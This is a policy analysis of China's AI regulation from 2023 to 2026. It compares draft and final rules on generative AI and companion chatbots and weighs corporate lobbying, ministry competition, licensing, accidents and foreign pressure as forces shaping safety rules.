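### The generative AI measures of 2023

The best-documented case of influence began in April 2023, when the CAC published draft rules for services like ChatGPT. The final text appeared in July. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, and *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cooley, adds the change on users' identity.

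| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Scope | Services for "the public", with no definition | Exempts organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public |
| Illegal output | Providers must keep it from recurring within three months | Providers must stop, remove and report it |
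| Penalties | Include fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and closure of the service | Suspension of the service, with no fines of the measures' own |
| Users | No profiling from what they type, and they must prove their identity | Neither rule |
| Security assessment | All public services | Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Foreign services | No provision for blocking them | The CAC can have them blocked |
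| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |

The later version still required output to respect "core socialist values", and it gave inspectors a firmer right to technical help and data. The fines it dropped, at most about 14,000 dollars, would have mattered little to a large company. The change on training data mattered most, because a model that learns from the open internet cannot meet the standard in the April draft. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, estimates that the draft would have set Chinese companies back by months.

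Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that the search company Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, quietly lobbied for changes to the text. Sun and Zeng also name Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies whose feedback appears to have influenced it. A lawyer who has represented Alibaba told the *New York Times* that some influential companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage.

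The CAC already knew about the other pressures on it when it published its strict draft in April 2023, so they cannot by themselves explain why it changed its mind. The economy had grown by only 3.1 per cent in 2022, the United States had restricted chip exports that October, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Later events cannot explain the change either. The consultation closed on 10 May and the CAC approved the final text on 23 May, before youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June and before the premier publicly encouraged the big internet companies in July, which Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, covered at the time.

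Between April and late May, the CAC heard from companies and scholars and had to get other agencies to agree. Scholars wanted many of the same changes as the companies, and the planning commission, whose job is to promote growth, was the second agency to sign, after the CAC. Lobbying probably helped, but its effect is impossible to separate from the influence of the scholars and the other agencies.

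Even if companies caused every change, most would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because dropping an impossible requirement does not obviously harm the public. The removal of the ban on profiling is a better candidate for capture, since companies could have obeyed the ban, but no published account establishes who asked for its removal.

### More rules but no general law

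In 2023 China's government planned to submit a general AI law to the legislature. It then delayed the law and kept adding narrower rules. A revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI, but the clause created no new binding duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Three groups of legal scholars have published model laws, but none has legal force. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a general law, but by July the government intended to speed up legislation, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). China still had no general AI law in late 2026.

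Rules on companion chatbots followed a path similar to that of the 2023 measures. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the draft of December 2025 with the final version of April 2026. The draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final version requires "necessary intervention measures" and notifying a guardian or emergency contact. It also added an exemption for everyday tutoring and office tools. But the CAC and its co-signers banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for children under 14. A service must also undergo a security assessment when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the University of Cologne.

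Draft rules sometimes get stricter. A draft on ethics reviews required universities and companies to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit". The industry ministry and nine other bodies removed that condition in April 2026.

Enforcement has become stricter too. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalised two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, in 2026 for failing to label AI-generated content properly. In September TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers agents and open-source models. The framework is not binding, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the previous version could preview future standards.

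The companies are commercially strong. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of more than $6 billion. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which topped a popular coding leaderboard within a day, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). The next day Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, and warned of its risks in the same speech.

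### Which way capture runs

One view is that the state directs the companies. Officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's managers, and some DeepSeek employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. The planning commission blocked a foreign takeover of the agent developer Manus, according to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026). Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes how political requirements increasingly enter the design of AI systems. No large American developer works under such controls.

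The other view is that growth targets and rivalry with the United States let the companies block safety rules. The delayed law and the softened drafts support this. So does the party slogan "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," which the legal scholar Zhang Linghan used in the title of an analysis of the 2023 measures. The slogan helps Chinese companies resist regulation in roughly the way the "race with China" argument helps American ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the *New York Times* that the party wants AI rules light enough not to stall growth or scare away investors.

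Export controls show how hard it is to choose between these views. In July 2026 the commerce ministry discussed curbs on the most advanced models, including open-weight ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, as Quartz (2026) reported from a Reuters story. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft that followed on 16 October. It would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or anything already public as open source. The companies could therefore keep selling most of what they sell abroad. However, there was no earlier draft to compare with this one, and Beijing has its own reasons for supporting open models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* counts them as a hedge against American chip controls.

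The companies have won changes where their wishes matched the leaders' growth plans. They have not removed political censorship, and the companion rules became stricter on children. No documented case shows a company stopping a rule that the leaders wanted, so "veto" is too strong a word for their influence.

The risks from frontier models lie mostly outside both struggles. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the CAC drew attention to loss of control over AI in September 2026. But a major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*). The lack of binding rules on such risks may therefore reflect what officials believe rather than capture, although the public is no better protected either way.

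### Ministries, discipline and licences

Chinese ministries compete for authority over new subjects, and under fragmented authoritarianism any of them can slow a rule down. With AI this has tended to loosen rules, as in 2023, when six agencies joined the CAC in rulemaking. Competition would help safety if some agency's standing depended on preventing accidents. The closest candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad but has no power to regulate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, leaders' agreements with the United States will produce "a channel rather than a process".

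Party discipline is even less suited to the job, because it is triggered by corruption or disloyalty rather than by unsafe models. On 6 November 2026 the legislature removed Li Lecheng as industry minister, and Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) gave no reason. Nothing public links the removal to AI. The platform crackdown showed that private founders also have reason to fear the leaders, but that fear pushes companies to avoid political trouble, not necessarily to test their models well.

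Licensing is the party-state's strongest tool. A chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC before launch. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can declare compliance for their apps in mainland China. App stores are therefore becoming part of the licensing system.

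At present these checks mainly serve censorship, and the CAC's audits concentrate on how models answer politically sensitive questions. Officials could also test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and they would not need a new agency to do it. But under the 2023 exemption for organisations that do not serve the public, a lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything. The ethics committees might review such a project, though the company appoints them.

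The state could also limit computing power or block a share sale, as it blocked Ant's. Computing capacity does constrain these firms. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had too little, according to Scientific American. But Beijing wants its labs to have more chips, so it is unlikely to ration them for safety. Listings at least force some disclosure. Zhipu warned investors that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant, but the rules it described were largely about information control.

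### Accidents and foreign pressure

Public accidents have most reliably made regulators cautious. In March 2025 three university students died in a Xiaomi car that had been using its assisted-driving mode. Regulators then slowed approvals for more autonomous systems, which carmakers had expected that year. In early 2026 security worries about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, led to official warnings and then a draft guide from TC260 on using it safely. Both responses served safety more than political control.

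They also depended on ordinary people seeing harm from products already in use. Censors can suppress news of an accident, and one inside a lab might never become public, especially where staff know things the state treats as secret. The response may also be limited to the product involved.

Foreign pressure has both eased and added to the constraints on Chinese AI firms. The Carnegie Endowment counts the American chip controls of 2022 among the reasons China loosened its AI rules. After Kimi K3 appeared, a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models on a large scale, and the US treasury secretary said sanctions would be "on the table", according to Lawfare. Sanctions would punish copying, so Moonshot could avoid them without making its models safer.

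Fear of a foreign model seems to have done more. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, though it also led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. The commerce ministry justified its October export controls partly by citing the danger of AI that writes malicious software. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. To use that channel, Chinese officials would have to learn of incidents from their own labs, which gives them a reason to require the labs to report them.
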